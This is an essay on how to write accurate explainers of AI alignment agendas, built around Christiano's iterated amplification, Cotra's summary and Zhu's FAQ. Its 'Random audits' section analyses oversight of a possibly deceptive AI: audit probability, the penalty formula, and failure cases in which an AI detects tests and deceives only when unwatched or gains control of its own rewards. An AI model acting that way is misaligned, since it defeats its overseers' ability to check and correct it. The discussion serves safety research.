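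If A passes, B will press, because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is more than the 1.5 B expects from passing. A therefore expects 1.8 from pressing, 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from passing, and 2 from surrendering. So A surrenders, although both players had the same options. The original argument relies on one player's gain always being the other's loss, which is not the case in this game.

### What a glossary leaves unsettled

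Dai's entry distinguishes "short-term" from "narrow" but defines neither. In the comments under the list, someone asked for definitions and said they thought serving "narrow preferences" meant doing what the user said, even if the user would change their mind on reflection. Another commenter replied that "narrow" described a kind of value learning, and that Christiano had never meant to introduce the phrase "narrow preferences" in the old post. The first commenter then asked what to call the preferences that an AI might learn by mistake. The answer was "preferences-as-elicited", and the first commenter found it odd that the ideal had a shorter name than the common failure.

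They went on to discuss whether "current", "stated" and "elicited" meant the same thing, and whether "actual" meant the same as "reflective". Another comment proposed retitling one of Dai's entries to refer to "narrow preferences", the phrase that the correction had ruled out. Christiano's admission was already public, but readers still had to combine it with his other statements, and they did so in different ways.

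Another commenter doubted that the confusion was resolved, having gone back and forth about why anyone should expect iterated amplification to avoid catastrophe. The reason could be that the process starts from safe human behaviour, that corrigible systems correct their own errors, or that researchers will invent ways to prevent rare but disastrous failures. Yudkowsky seemed to have assumed the first, and Christiano's reply seemed to point to the last. Better definitions wouldn't remove this doubt, so an explainer has to say how much of the case for safety depends on corrigibility as well as what the word means.

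### A misreading by specialists

The DeepMind group that developed recursive reward modelling misread "amplification", the agenda's central term. Jan Leike, who led the work and later had trouble saying how the proposal related to Christiano's, recalled that while developing their ideas they had understood amplification to mean roughly training a model to copy the steps of an expert's reasoning. After the group consulted Christiano and Andreas Stuhlmüller, another researcher working on ways to break reasoning into parts, their paper called this method "imitating expert reasoning".

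The group had mistaken one way of carrying out the framework for the whole framework. Christiano confirmed in the public thread that recursive reward modelling also fits the framework, so the group had been contrasting their proposal with one that included it.

The consultation didn't clear up everything. Leike later read amplification too broadly, counting debate as an instance and describing amplification as a framework for training AI "with a human in the loop". Christiano replied that the human isn't essential, and that people might well start from a simple core of corrigible reasoning instead. The name may have added to the confusion, because Leike used "amplification" for the entire framework, which Christiano calls "iterated amplification", while Christiano's "amplification procedure" is only one of its two pieces.

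This is one researcher's brief recollection, and there is no public record of what Christiano and Stuhlmüller told the group. Still, the group were specialists who could read everything Christiano had published, and like Collins's physicists, they also needed a conversation. By contrast, Christiano wrote the later corrections in a public thread, so anyone writing an explainer can quote them without asking him again.

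### Dating each usage

A writer can avoid many of these mistakes by keeping a dated record of each important term, noting when the originator used each sense, quoting the latest definition and marking the senses the originator has since withdrawn. For "alignment", the latest entry below comes from AXRP (2021), an interview podcast whose host, Daniel Filan, asked Christiano what the word meant.

| Date | Christiano's usage | Status |
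|---|---|---|
| Before April 2018 | "The alignment problem" is how to build AI that shares human values, including the work of clarifying those values | Replaced by Christiano |
| April 2018 | An aligned AI is trying to do what its operator wants (*Clarifying "AI Alignment"*) | Current |
| 2019 | "Intent alignment" is the formal name and "alignment" is shorthand, as Dai reports | Current, but second-hand |
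| December 2021 | He says "alignment", then specifies "intent alignment" when asked (AXRP) | Latest, in his own words |

The originator's latest deliberate definition is a better guide to a word's meaning than their latest use of it, since Christiano began with the looser term even in that interview. Withdrawn senses need to stay in the record because readers will keep coming across them. The Arbital post, for example, has no notice that Christiano later disowned its use of "narrow". An entry for that word should give both meanings and the wrong conclusions a reader would draw from confusing them. Those conclusions can also be used to write questions for testing readers later.

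When a meaning is still unclear from the record, the writer has to ask the originator, and quoting a statement works better than asking a general question. During the exchange with Dai, Christiano wrote that he was "mostly intending to give up on communication here over the short term" because it seemed too hard. But he invited people to quote specific statements that confused them, so that he could clarify them, disagree or write them off as sloppy. Dai got him to correct his account of "narrow" by quoting him.

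## Writing a short summary or collecting the originator's own posts

Once the originator's terms are clear, a writer can summarize the agenda in a few pages or arrange the originator's posts, unedited, in a reading order. Paul Christiano's iterated amplification agenda has been explained in both ways. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a short summary, "Iterated Distillation and Amplification", which first appeared on Christiano's blog in early 2018. That March, habryka (2018), in *Explanation of Paul's AI-Alignment agenda by Ajeya Cotra*, recommended it to readers of the forum LessWrong as "very understandable". Christiano's collection followed later that year and included Cotra's summary.

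### What Cotra's summary covers

Cotra begins with a trade-off between broad and narrow methods of training an AI. Broad methods reward the AI for the eventual consequences of its actions, or have it infer people's deepest long-term values. The AI might then find strategies that no human would think of, but its goal would only be a stand-in for what people care about, and pursuing even an almost correct stand-in could end in disaster. With narrow methods, the AI copies an expert, infers the expert's immediate goals, or earns a reward for each step that a person finds reasonable. They are less risky, but they keep the AI near human ability. Cotra asks how people could build an AI far more capable than the best humans if they can only align AIs that act much as humans do.

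Cotra's answer is Christiano's loop, which she illustrates with a personal assistant. A person, H, trains an AI, A[0], to do the job as H would. H then asks one copy of A[0] to schedule the client's meetings, another to order lunch and another to balance the client's budget. By combining their results, H makes better decisions than H could alone. This team trains A[1], which joins H in a stronger team, and so on. In her pseudocode, each round replaces A with Distill(Amplify(H, A)).

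She ends with three conditions that she thinks are necessary but probably not sufficient. Two are Christiano's hopes that both steps preserve alignment, but she leaves out his proviso that the expert must be "smart enough" relative to the agent it trains. The third is that at least some people can raise their abilities without limit by delegating to assistants. She is otherwise careful not to claim too much, describing the scheme as a template that relies on capabilities nobody has yet and leaving open how much the training would cost.

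### How far the Go analogy holds

Cotra explains the loop by comparing it with AlphaGo Zero, the Go program in which a slow search and a fast network improve each other. The comparison works well for capability. It also extends to the end point, since AlphaGo Zero's training can continue until the search no longer changes the network's choices, and HCH is the corresponding end point of Christiano's loop.

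The comparison is less helpful about safety. Cotra points out that the search is a fixed algorithm, and that it improves on the network's first choice for a clear reason: it looks further ahead. Amplification has no such algorithm in her account. A reader also queried her reference to a "policy network". AlphaGo Zero has a single network that outputs both a choice of moves and an estimate of who will win. DeepMind trained the estimate on the results of finished games. Christiano's loop has no such outside standard, so leaving the estimate out makes the two loops look more alike than they are.

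Readers may also misunderstand which methods the agenda covers. In *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, Nguyen described the agenda as a safe version of self-play, in which an AI learns by playing against itself. Christiano commented that the loop has no particular connection with self-play, and that he thought a later DeepMind program used the loop on single-player games. The early examples happened to be board games, but Christiano wanted to compete with deep learning in general.

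### "Distillation is only imitation"

Alex Zhu, who discussed the agenda with Christiano many times before writing his FAQ, says people commonly mistake the agenda for nothing more than running an aligned assistant for longer, training a new assistant to imitate the result and repeating this, much as AlphaGo Zero improves its network. Zhu says this explains how the AI becomes more capable but omits critical parts of how it is supposed to stay aligned.

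Zhu makes the correction in answer 1.2.3, where an imagined questioner worries that imitation loses small details, which might be tolerable in one round but would leave the questioner uneasy about the AI after 100. Zhu agrees and explains that Christiano would therefore also train the AI for robustness and use semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the amplified team helps to set the AI's reward. Imitation mainly gets the new AI started. Most of the assurance of alignment comes from the reinforcement learning, during which the AI also has to answer questions about its reasoning and is penalized if the answers reveal subversive thoughts.

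Dai made a similar correction in his *List of resolved confusions about IDA*, under the heading "distill ≈ RL" (reinforcement learning). He wrote that summaries often describe distillation as supervised learning, while Christiano and others working on the agenda usually have reinforcement learning in mind. A commenter still wondered whether imitation was a small enough part for "≈" to be accurate, because Christiano had once written that he would preferentially design his schemes around a combination of imitation and reinforcement learning. Christiano's later comment to Nguyen supports Dai's correction, since he called maximising the overseer's approval "my preferred approach to distillation". The safest short description is probably "mostly reinforcement learning, often with some imitation".

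One reader of Cotra's summary thought the scheme's safety depended on the training method. Suppose A[0] is useless, and each team consists of one person and two copies of the latest AI. Then A[1] imitates one person, and A[2] imitates a person helped by two copies of A[1], or three people in total. A[n] imitates 2ⁿ − 1 people, so after ten rounds the AI imitates a group of 1,023. The reader considered this safe because they thought imitation was safe. They thought the scheme was unsafe if the team instead scores the AI's actions and the AI tries to maximise its score, and they asked for separate names for the two designs.

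The same arithmetic helps explain how the loop relates to HCH. Another reader noticed that Cotra's assistants, unlike the copies in HCH, never call on assistants of their own. They don't need to in the imitation version, because each round of training builds one more layer of the tree into the assistant.

Cotra did not rule out reinforcement learning, since one of her narrow methods rewards the AI step by step. But she describes the core idea as training a model to "imitate" better decisions, and her worked example starts with imitation. She also leaves out Christiano's proviso, so her readers have less reason to ask why the team should be more capable than the AI it trains. One reader observed that the "overseer" in the imitation version is passive and doesn't oversee anything. So the summary allowed this misreading and probably encouraged it. Christiano's published work may have done so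 too, since the AI in his 2018 experiments learned by predicting the team's answers. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) describes those experiments as covering only "simple toy algorithmic domains".

The mistake matters because imitation and reinforcement learning fail in different ways. Dai noted that existing writing on the agenda had neglected an outer alignment problem with reinforcement learning, roughly that the reward may not express what people want. Someone who thinks the AI only imitates would look for copying errors and overlook this problem.

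Cotra's brief mention of step-by-step rewards led to a long exchange in the comments. A reader asked whether an AI rewarded for reasonable actions would create situations in which its actions looked especially reasonable, like a villain who stages a public threat to be seen defeating it. A reply suggested rewarding each step by how much a person thinks it improves the situation. But the total of these rewards depends only on the first and last ratings. If the person rates four successive situations 5, 6, 8 and 9, the rewards are 1, 2 and 1, which total 4, the difference between the last rating and the first. The AI is therefore again trying to reach whatever final situation looks best, which the narrow methods were supposed to avoid.

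The answer was that this seemed fine over short periods. Unlike a broad method, the narrow method doesn't require people to judge actions they can't understand by consequences they can observe. A six-minute summary has no room for this exchange, but it could have included a sentence warning that the choice of reward is an open problem.

### "Distillation has to copy a person"

Another commenter argued that Christiano's plan already requires something close to uploading, the technology to copy a person's mind onto a computer. If so, most of the plan would be unnecessary, because a trusted team of uploaded people running at high speed could stop dangerous AIs from arising and work out what to do next without further rounds of amplification.

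Christiano replied that his plan needs nothing like uploading. The first round is to train a model by reinforcement learning, possibly combined with imitation, which people could already do. The first assistant did not have to reach human level, and he expected it to be better than people in some respects and worse in others.

The commenter then quoted the condition in Cotra's summary that had suggested the idea, which was that distillation should turn an aligned agent H into a much faster one that "behaves as H would have behaved", without losing important aspects of what H values. Christiano agreed that the phrase "seems wrong/sloppy". H's intelligence was only a rough upper limit for the new agent's. In Cotra's defence, he said people often describe imitation this way without meaning that the copy is perfect, though he agreed that it was unusually confusing here.

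This did not fully satisfy the commenter, who thought an AI would have to be human-like to preserve anything as complicated as a person's values. Christiano answered that the AI would try to help H get what H wants, and would represent most of H's values only indirectly, as "what the operator wants". The commenter then wondered whether the one living person at the top would become a bottleneck for any complex plan.

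Here the summary caused the misreading. Besides the sentence about H's behaviour, Cotra asked readers to assume that A[0] reaches nearly human level. She said plainly that current systems could not do this, but the assumption was easy to mistake for part of the plan. A commenter under Dai's list recalled thinking that the AI would be "basically human-level" after the first round. Christiano said he would probably correct the wording. A later reader found it unchanged on the blog and in the collected version, which came out after the exchange.

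Once the error is corrected, Cotra's readers have to ask how an AI that starts out worse than people at some tasks ever catches up. One answer on the forum used Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. Nobody can collect 10,000 examples of people proving theorems that difficult, but exam answers are plentiful, and an AI trained on them can solve exam questions instantly. With its help, a reasonably smart person can solve, in an hour, problems that break down into exam questions, and the solutions train the next AI. The person who gave this answer doubted that someone of median mathematical ability would ever get as far as Fermat's theorem this way. The answer still shows why the loop alternates between its two steps, which is hard to work out from the assistant example, where A[0] is nearly as good as H from the start.

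### "A human always directs amplification"

Cotra calls amplification "an interactive process directed by human decisions" when she contrasts her scheme with AlphaGo Zero's search. A critic who used her notation noted that there is always a "human in the loop", because H appears in every round. Christiano, however, told Leike that the human is not essential, and he wrote in a comment to Nguyen that the amplification and distillation steps are "both just programs" that call the AI and can run indefinitely.

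Nguyen disputes Cotra's phrase in a footnote. A human might direct the process while the AI is still learning to split tasks, but Nguyen expects the AI will eventually have to do both steps itself or lose to competitors. This was Nguyen's own inference, and Christiano's comment did not address the footnote.

Cotra accurately describes one version of the scheme, and the paper by Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei also includes a person in the team. But her sentence wrongly presents that version as the general method, much as the DeepMind group equated amplification with imitating an expert's reasoning. The summary caused the misreading, but a reader could also have got it from Christiano's paper.

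Someone who believes that a person has to split every task may conclude that the team will be too slow to produce enough training examples, as one reader worried. They may also feel reassured, thinking that a person is watching every decision. People may not lose control even though the human is absent from amplification. A commenter on Nguyen's account suggested that people could still stop the process and change the algorithm, though whether the AI would let them depends on its corrigibility.

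Cotra's pseudocode helped settle a related confusion. She writes that the team of H and A[0] "takes over the role of H as the overseer" in the next round. One reader took this to mean that the team replaces H, and suggested changing the pseudocode to match. Another replied that H remains the same person throughout, as in the original pseudocode. But a formula with a fixed H in every round also makes it look as if the human can never leave.

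### Putting the originator's posts in order

The collected sequence keeps Christiano's own wording, at the cost of much more reading. Before publishing it, Christiano announced 24 posts in five parts, with a new post every two or three days on average and Zhu's FAQ as an appendix:

1. Four posts state the problem, including his definition of alignment.
2. Four posts give the intuitions behind the scheme, among them the posts on HCH and corrigibility.
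3. Five posts describe the scheme, beginning with Cotra's summary.
4. Four posts explain what researchers still need to do.
5. Seven posts discuss possible approaches to those tasks.

The posts are ordered by argument rather than by date. His 2018 post defining alignment is in the first part and his 2017 post on corrigibility is in the second, so readers who start at the beginning meet the current definition early but have to notice when a later post in the sequence reflects his earlier thinking. The sequence gives a better picture than Cotra does of how much work remains, because 11 of its 24 posts are about open problems, whereas Cotra covers what has to go right in three conditions and a short discussion of costs.

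For the third part, Christiano advises readers to concentrate on whichever of the first four posts they find clearest and skim the rest, since all four describe variants of one idea. This is sensible advice for someone who is stuck, because people find different things easy. But Cotra's summary was one of the four in the announced order, and many readers will have found it the clearest. Christiano says the next post, "Benign model-free RL", describes iterated amplification as a general outline that can use any algorithm for reward learning, amplification or robustness. Someone who followed his advice could study Cotra's personal assistant example closely and skim the post most likely to correct the idea that distillation is only imitation. Readers would be safer if they started with the clearest variant and then checked which of its features the others share.

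Nguyen, who had no background in machine learning or AI safety and spent about four weeks on the agenda, found that the sequence "can be quite difficult to understand", while Cotra's summary was easy but limited in scope and short on detail. Length is only part of the difficulty. One reader asked why Cotra's summary and the 2018 paper say so little about the efficiency of training. Someone who knew the agenda well replied that Christiano's posts often discuss it, but that this is hard to realise because they are "quite scattered". Putting the posts in order doesn't bring together what he says about one subject in several of them. A curator could do this by adding a short introduction to each post, saying what it adds and which statements its author has since revised.

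### Writing down what a field already shares

"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, is a case with no single originator to consult. It examines what happens if training produces a model that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, which may differ from the goal its developers intended. Many readers would call the paper original research. One commenter on the forum regards it as an explainer, because many alignment researchers were already using its ideas before it was written, and ranks it among the most valuable explainers in the field.

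If the commenter is right, many researchers could have spotted a mistake in Hubinger and colleagues' account, because it described ideas they all used. Only Christiano could say whether Cotra's summary matched his views. But the researchers might also have disagreed about which version of their shared ideas was right, and nobody could have settled the matter.

The text was hard for outsiders despite wide agreement among specialists. The commenter was replying to a newcomer who had written an explainer of the text's first part. The newcomer had found every sentence dense on first reading, and the text became much easier only after months in the field.

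## Writing an FAQ: Alex Zhu's account of Christiano's agenda

An FAQ can start from what readers have misunderstood. A short summary has little room for these misunderstandings, and a collection of posts leaves them scattered. Alex Zhu wrote *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, posted on LessWrong on 1 July 2018, after being very confused about Christiano's agenda himself and talking to others who were similarly confused. It takes about 19 minutes to read, according to *Research Agendas*, a list of posts on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the forum. That is three times as long as Cotra's summary and about half as long as Nguyen's later account.

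### Objections in the order a reader would raise them

Zhu wrote the FAQ to clear up common misunderstandings of Christiano's agenda. He doesn't offer it as an introduction, for which he recommends Cotra's summary, or as an airtight defence of the agenda. He also warns that, unless he states otherwise, the views in it are "my own views of Paul's views".

The FAQ has 29 questions in four parts. Three concern what the agenda is trying to achieve, 14 concern alignment, ten concern whether the resulting AI would be useful, and two concern the work's progress. Within each part, the questions often read like a conversation with a sceptic. For example, the sceptic asks how an AI could ever learn something as complicated as human values. Zhu replies that it learns something simpler, roughly how a person would rate each action on seeing it. The sceptic objects that the AI might merely learn to look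 good. Zhu answers that its trainers also reward it for explaining its actions in as much detail as they ask for. The sceptic then asks why the explanations should be true. Zhu admits that nothing guarantees this, but he thinks honesty is probably the easiest way for the AI to earn its reward, because false explanations tend to fail when checked.

This is an advantage over a summary, which would probably compress the exchange into a statement that the AI learns to explain itself honestly and leave out the "probably" attached to the last step.

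Zhu also explains what the agenda leaves undone. It doesn't aim for an AI that can prevent nuclear war by itself, though an AI that did the work of 1,000 competent people over ten years might help its operators a good deal in preventing one. He lists four major open problems: guaranteeing good behaviour in the worst case, finding out what an AI's internal workings represent, formalising corrigibility, and amplifying an AI without making it misaligned. He can't say how anyone will learn to split tasks well, beyond pointing to examples that the research organisation Ought might later publish. Asked how close the agenda is to completion, he answers "Not very close", and adds that people often mistake Christiano's optimism about the agenda for a belief that he has solved alignment.

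Eighteen of the 29 answers include a "See:" note listing relevant writings, mostly Christiano's posts. These notes let readers check Zhu's account and serve as an index to posts that Christiano wrote over several years. However, most of them cite a whole post rather than a particular section or comment, and Zhu doesn't mark which sentences in an answer come from the posts listed under it. Some of the answers that most need a source have none, including the one on why the AI's explanations should be honest and the one correcting the idea that distillation is only imitation.

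### Random audits

In answer 1.2.5, the sceptic asks why a newly trained AI, which is more powerful than the people and assistants who came before it, couldn't manipulate them all. Zhu replies that each round takes two steps forward and one step back, so the new AI is stronger than its predecessor but much weaker than the amplified team that trains it. In the earlier example, the AI went from 10 to 13 while the team was at 16. The team can therefore see through any subversive plan if it looks hard enough. Looking that hard takes a lot of resources, so the team does it rarely and at random, and punishes any subversion extremely harshly. Zhu compares this to a government that tortures and murders the families of the tax evaders it catches, so that even someone 99 per cent sure of getting away with evasion wouldn't try it.

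The FAQ has no formula for how harsh the punishment must be, but it is easy to derive one. Let g be what the AI gains from a deception that nobody catches, L the penalty if the team catches it, and p the probability of an audit. Suppose that honesty earns nothing extra and that an audit always exposes a deception. The expected value of deceiving is then

(1 − p) × g − p × L,

which is negative only if

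L > ((1 − p) / p) × g.

With p = 0.01, the penalty must be more than 99 times the gain. Auditing one action in ten would lower this to 9 times, and auditing one in a thousand would raise it to 999 times.

In another answer, Zhu notes that corporations' honesty depends on how common audits are, how thorough they are, and how bad it is to get caught. If an audit exposes a deception only with probability d, then p × d replaces p in the formula. An auditor who checks one case in 100 and misses half the deceptions in those cases needs a penalty of more than 199 times the gain. If the auditor can't recognise the deception at all, no penalty is large enough to deter it.

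So the tax analogy assumes quite a lot:

- The inspector can understand the accounts. Zhu says in answer 1.1.3 that getting comprehensible descriptions of an AI's reasoning is a major open problem. A commenter asked how people who need an explanation to understand what the AI is doing could judge whether the explanation was correct, although checking an answer may be easier than finding it.
- The taxpayer can't tell which returns the inspector will check. An AI that could recognise an audit would deceive only when nobody was looking, and for those deceptions p would be zero.
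- The government will still be in power afterwards. If a successful deception gave the AI control of its own rewards, nobody would be left to impose the penalty.
- The taxpayer knows about the punishment and fears it. One commenter found the passage "unnecessarily anthropomorphic". Training changes an AI in response to rewards and penalties it has actually received, and an AI that deceived every time would, with p = 0.01, go unpunished about 99 times for each penalty.

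The second assumption led to a long exchange in the comments. One participant imagined an AI that spends 99 per cent of its thinking on behaving well and a hidden 1 per cent on working out whether it is still being tested. Christiano agreed that this was the threat to plan for. He suggested giving the testers advantages that nobody has once the AI is in use, such as the ability to set its internal states directly, or giving them an easier job, such as finding any input that makes the AI think something remotely suspicious. He said the question was whether a dangerous input would be much more likely to turn up during testing than afterwards.

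Christiano also explained the value of random checks without mentioning fear, using results from online learning. This branch of machine-learning theory proves limits on how far an algorithm's total performance over a long series of decisions can fall short of a good alternative's. If the team evaluates a random fraction x of the decisions, a similar limit holds, but it is 1/x times as large, so checking one decision in 100 could allow 100 times the total shortfall. That may be tolerable when each mistake is small and the AI can learn from it. The limit doesn't help with irrecoverable mistakes, and Christiano wanted a separate guarantee against those.

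Christiano also described the checks differently. Zhu writes about auditing the AI's justifications and punishing it for subversive thoughts. Christiano told the participant who had worried about the hidden 1 per cent to picture an overseer who inspects the AI's actions and tests how it would behave in hypothetical situations, looking inside it only to help with these checks. Someone who had memorised answer 1.2.5 could repeat the story about taxes and still give the wrong emphasis when asked what the overseer examines.

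### Two billion years of thinking

Christiano's agenda depends on many limited thinkers together achieving what none could alone, so the sceptic asks in 2.2.2 why a simple AI assistant should be able to reach arbitrarily difficult conclusions this way. The answer mixes Christiano's views with Zhu's. Zhu attributes one claim to Christiano, that most people above some threshold of intelligence are "universal" reasoners and chimpanzees aren't. A universal reasoner could carry out any computation by reflecting for long enough. Zhu also states that every difficult insight comes from a chain of easier ones, but doesn't say whose view this is.

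The best-remembered part of the answer is probably an argument that Zhu introduces with "I'd claim". He thinks we find the idea of universality counterintuitive because we can't imagine what someone could do with enough time. Suppose that a person with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years. Suppose also that a person with an IQ of 160 needs 100 years to make the progress that the first would make in one, and that the same ratio holds between 140 and 160 and between 120 and 140. Then a person with an IQ of 120 could prove the theorem in

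2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 2,000,000,000 years.

The multiplication is correct, but the argument mostly restates its conclusion. Anyone who doubts that a person of IQ 120 could ever prove the theorem will also doubt that 100 years of that person's thinking always equals one year of a cleverer person's. The ratio has to hold for even the hardest steps of the proof, and it fails if any step needs an idea that the slower thinker could never have.

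The starting figure is also doubtful. Zhu defends it by noting that people with IQs under 180 have made most mathematical progress. But those people were numerous and read one another's work, so the history of mathematics contains far more than 2,000 years of one person's thinking. This matters less, because the argument requires only that the number be finite. If the first person needed two million years, the last would need two trillion, which is still finite.

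A more serious difficulty is that the series has no natural end. Another step down gives 200 billion years for a person with an IQ of 100, and enough further steps would make a universal reasoner out of a chimpanzee, which Christiano denies. The ratio must therefore fail somewhere, and Zhu's argument contains no reason why it should fail below 120 and not above it. (Yudkowsky wrote in the comments that a person of IQ 100 couldn't build an aligned person of IQ 140 even in 1,000 years, but on Zhu's ratio those years would be worth only about five weeks at IQ 140.)

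Readers can reject this argument and still accept Christiano's claim, but they can also wrongly conclude that they have refuted him. Christiano accepted the finished FAQ as a reasonable account of his views, but the supporting arguments in it are not necessarily all his. Zhu writes "I'd claim" here and "Paul thinks" elsewhere in the same answer, which is more than many writers do, but a reader in a hurry will miss the difference. A line under each answer stating which parts were Zhu's own would have made it harder to miss.

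### Which HCH?

Answer 2.2.1 is about HCH, the idealised tree in which a person answers questions by consulting copies of himself. Zhu reports that Christiano had changed what he meant by the term. The version with Hugh and his question-answering machine, which most people still had in mind, is now called "weak HCH". In "strong HCH", or simply HCH, the copies can also communicate with one another directly and read from and write to a shared memory. This lets them do any computation, so the tree structure no longer limits what they can work out. An explainer that relied on the old post's definition would misstate what Christiano meant by the time of the FAQ.

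Zhu then warns that people very often misunderstand how HCH relates to the AIs that the loop produces. He says we should picture corrigible AI assistants in the boxes of the tree, not humans. He adds that no AI in the process ever thinks like an HCH, and that amplification is the closest thing to it.

| | Who answers the smaller questions | What they can share |
|---|---|---|
| Weak HCH | Copies that can consult further copies without end | Questions and answers |
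| Strong HCH | The same | Also direct messages and a common memory |
| Amplification | Copies of the latest AI | Depends on the procedure |
| The AI after distillation | Nobody has to, because one trained AI does the task | Nothing |

Zhu begins the answer by telling readers to expect the AI to think in ways an HCH would approve of. Despite many conversations with Christiano, he writes at the end that he is still confused about the sense in which an HCH approves of the AI's thinking, and about what this implies for the AI's abilities.

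The admission is still useful, because readers who get stuck at the same point learn that they haven't missed something obvious, and the next writer knows what to ask Christiano. It also makes the rest of the FAQ easier to trust, since Zhu has shown that he will say when he doesn't understand something. He does so again in 2.2.5, where he is "somewhat confused" about how a strong HCH whose members know no calculus would learn enough to build a rocket. The warning in 2.2.1 would have been more useful at the start of the answer, next to the claim it qualifies.

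Even with the confusion acknowledged, one reader commented that they still didn't understand the difference between HCH and amplification. They had first thought that the assistants in HCH were copies of the human, while those in amplification were AIs from the previous round. They gave up this sensible reading of Christiano's original definition because Zhu had said not to picture humans in the boxes. They then guessed that the two differed in how many layers of assistants they allowed.

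Zhu had contributed to the problem by defining HCH using a human called Hugh, telling readers not to picture humans, and then, in 2.2.5, describing the humans in a strong HCH as "workers" in something like an ant colony. These passages are consistent if one can construct an HCH from any agent that answers questions, such as Hugh or an AI assistant, and Zhu does use the phrase "an HCH of the corrigible assistant". One sentence explaining this might have kept the reader from abandoning a good first guess.

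### Corrections from the comments

Another commenter thought that Christiano's aim was much more ambitious than Zhu had described. Zhu writes that the agenda would let people build assistants that can "substantially assist" them, whereas the commenter understood Christiano to want aligned AI that is at least 90 per cent as efficient as competing unaligned AI at any objective. If an unaligned AI could do a job in 90 days, an aligned one would have to do it in 100 days or less.

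Zhu's opening answer does say that the assistants should be competitive with unaligned alternatives, but it gives no figure, and "substantially assist" is easier to remember. An assistant can meet that looser standard and still fail Christiano's. One that took three years over the 90-day job might still be a great help to its owners, but a developer in a race would have a strong reason to use the unaligned one. The phrase remains in the FAQ, so only people who read the comments will find the correction.

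A more technical objection was to the argument that safety carries over from one round to the next. Zhu refers readers to a post called "Two guarantees" in three answers but never says what the guarantees are. According to the comments, one is that the AI performs well on average, and the other, the control guarantee, is that it never works against its overseers' ability to correct it. Suppose the amplified team has both properties and trains a new AI. To show that the new AI also has them, the team must notice anything incorrigible that training introduced. The commenter pointed out that neither guarantee ensures this. A team that does well on average may still miss an obscure fault, and a team that is itself corrigible may fail to spot incorrigibility in others. The argument therefore seemed to need a third guarantee, that the team can detect violations in the AI it trains.

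Christiano replied that average performance could be enough if the team's task was to search for an input that would make the new AI behave badly. The team could repeat the search many times, so missing a fault in 10 per cent of searches would not mean that the AI failed on 10 per cent of inputs. If the searches were independent, the chance of ten searches all missing the fault would be one in ten billion. The commenter objected that the team might do well on average across many possible AIs and still fail on the one it was training. Christiano answered that about half of the team's work would be checking that particular AI, so a team that failed at this would also fail on average.

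The commenter then felt they were "finally starting to understand" his thinking, though they also asked what would happen if the AI were safe at most steps of training but not all. Christiano had moved the difficulty into the design of the search without removing it. He said that simply asking the team to find a bad input wouldn't work, and that finding a version that did was an important research goal. Zhu lists almost the same problem among the agenda's open questions in answer 3.1, but in answer 1.2.5 he writes as though the team's greater power solves it. A reader who consulted only 1.2.5 would come away too confident. People tend to read FAQs this way, looking up the question they have and skipping the rest.

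Some gaps were simpler. For example, one reader couldn't tell whether the AI is supposed to consult its overseer while in use, or whether consulting the overseer is the main safeguard or a backup. In his answer on corrigibility, Zhu mentions only that trainers teach the AI to ask when it is uncertain.

### What readers did with it

The strongest evidence in the FAQ's favour is a later comment from a reader who said it gave them their first understanding of the agenda "in its entirety", when before they had understood only separate pieces. They also called it a major factor in their coming to work on the agenda. The reader was probably Evan Hubinger, lead author of "Risks from Learned Optimization". His résumé lists theoretical safety research with Christiano at OpenAI, which fits the comment, though a few other people would fit it too.

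Zhu's FAQ was among the top ten of 20 AI posts in LessWrong's vote on the best writing of 2018. One reader described it as one of the big public steps in clarifying what Christiano meant, and another said they had learnt a lot from the argument it started between Christiano and Yudkowsky in the comments. Nguyen's 2020 account also refers to the FAQ.

The FAQ's popularity shows that people found it helpful, but not that they understood the agenda correctly. The reader who went on to work on the agenda is better evidence, because contributing to research is the highest of the three standards of transfer. But if that reader was Hubinger, he also worked with Christiano in person, the kind of contact that Collins's physicists needed too. The FAQ may have made him want to do the research and helped him know what to ask, and he may have learned the rest by talking with Christiano.

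## Getting the originator's review and stating what it covers

Christiano published Cotra's summary on his own blog, included it in his collection, and later agreed that one of its sentences was sloppy. Some readers had probably assumed, because the summary appeared there, that he had checked every line. Originators' involvement in explainers varies widely, so a writer who only thanks the originator "for comments" leaves readers to guess how much that person read and accepted. There are roughly six levels of sign-off.

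| Grade | What the originator did | What a reader may believe |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | This is the writer's own reading of published work |
| Consulted | Answered questions, perhaps without seeing the text | The writer could ask about difficult points, but any sentence may still be wrong |
| Proofread | Read a draft and had the chance to object | The parts they read probably contain no glaring mistake |
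| Partly annotated | Commented on some of the text, and the writer printed the comments | The comments give the originator's view on those points, and the text beyond them has no sign-off |
| Endorsed with reservations | Accepted the whole as fair while disagreeing with details | The originator holds the main claims, so it makes sense to argue with them |
| Co-authored | Put their name to the text | The originator answers for all of it |

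Intermediate levels of review are common. For example, the DeepMind group consulted Christiano about recursive reward modelling, and the researcher davidad proofread an explainer of his plan for AI safety.

Even a paper the originator co-wrote may not be a complete account of their agenda. Christiano co-wrote the 2018 paper on iterated amplification, and so vouched for its experiments, but they don't use his preferred approach to distillation. None of the grades shows whether the agenda would work, either. An originator who endorses an explainer accepts it as an account of their views, which may be mistaken.

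A printed comment on one sentence gives a reader more information about that sentence than an endorsement of the whole document does, so the table's order is also less of a ranking than it looks. Zhu's FAQ has the endorsement and Nguyen's account has the comments, and they suit different readers.

### Why Yudkowsky asked for an endorsement

Drafts of the FAQ contained what Zhu calls serious errors, which Christiano asked him to correct. Zhu made these errors despite being well informed and having unusually good access to Christiano, which suggests that consulting the originator is not enough on its own.

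When the FAQ appeared, Yudkowsky asked in the comments how far Christiano endorsed it. He didn't want to "invest huge amounts arguing with this" until he knew whether Christiano agreed with it, or at least agreed that it described a plausible source of their disagreement. He guessed that they disagreed because Christiano thought existing training methods, given far more computing power, could teach an AI something as complicated as corrigible behaviour without giving it bad motives of its own. Yudkowsky expected corrigibility to be very hard to learn from human-labelled examples, because he thought deference was unnatural for a mind.

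Zhu then wrote near the top of the FAQ that Christiano had no major disagreements with anything in it, might have put many small points differently, and endorsed it as a reasonable representation of his views. Zhu also mentioned the serious errors in the drafts. Another commenter pointed out the note in a reply to Yudkowsky.

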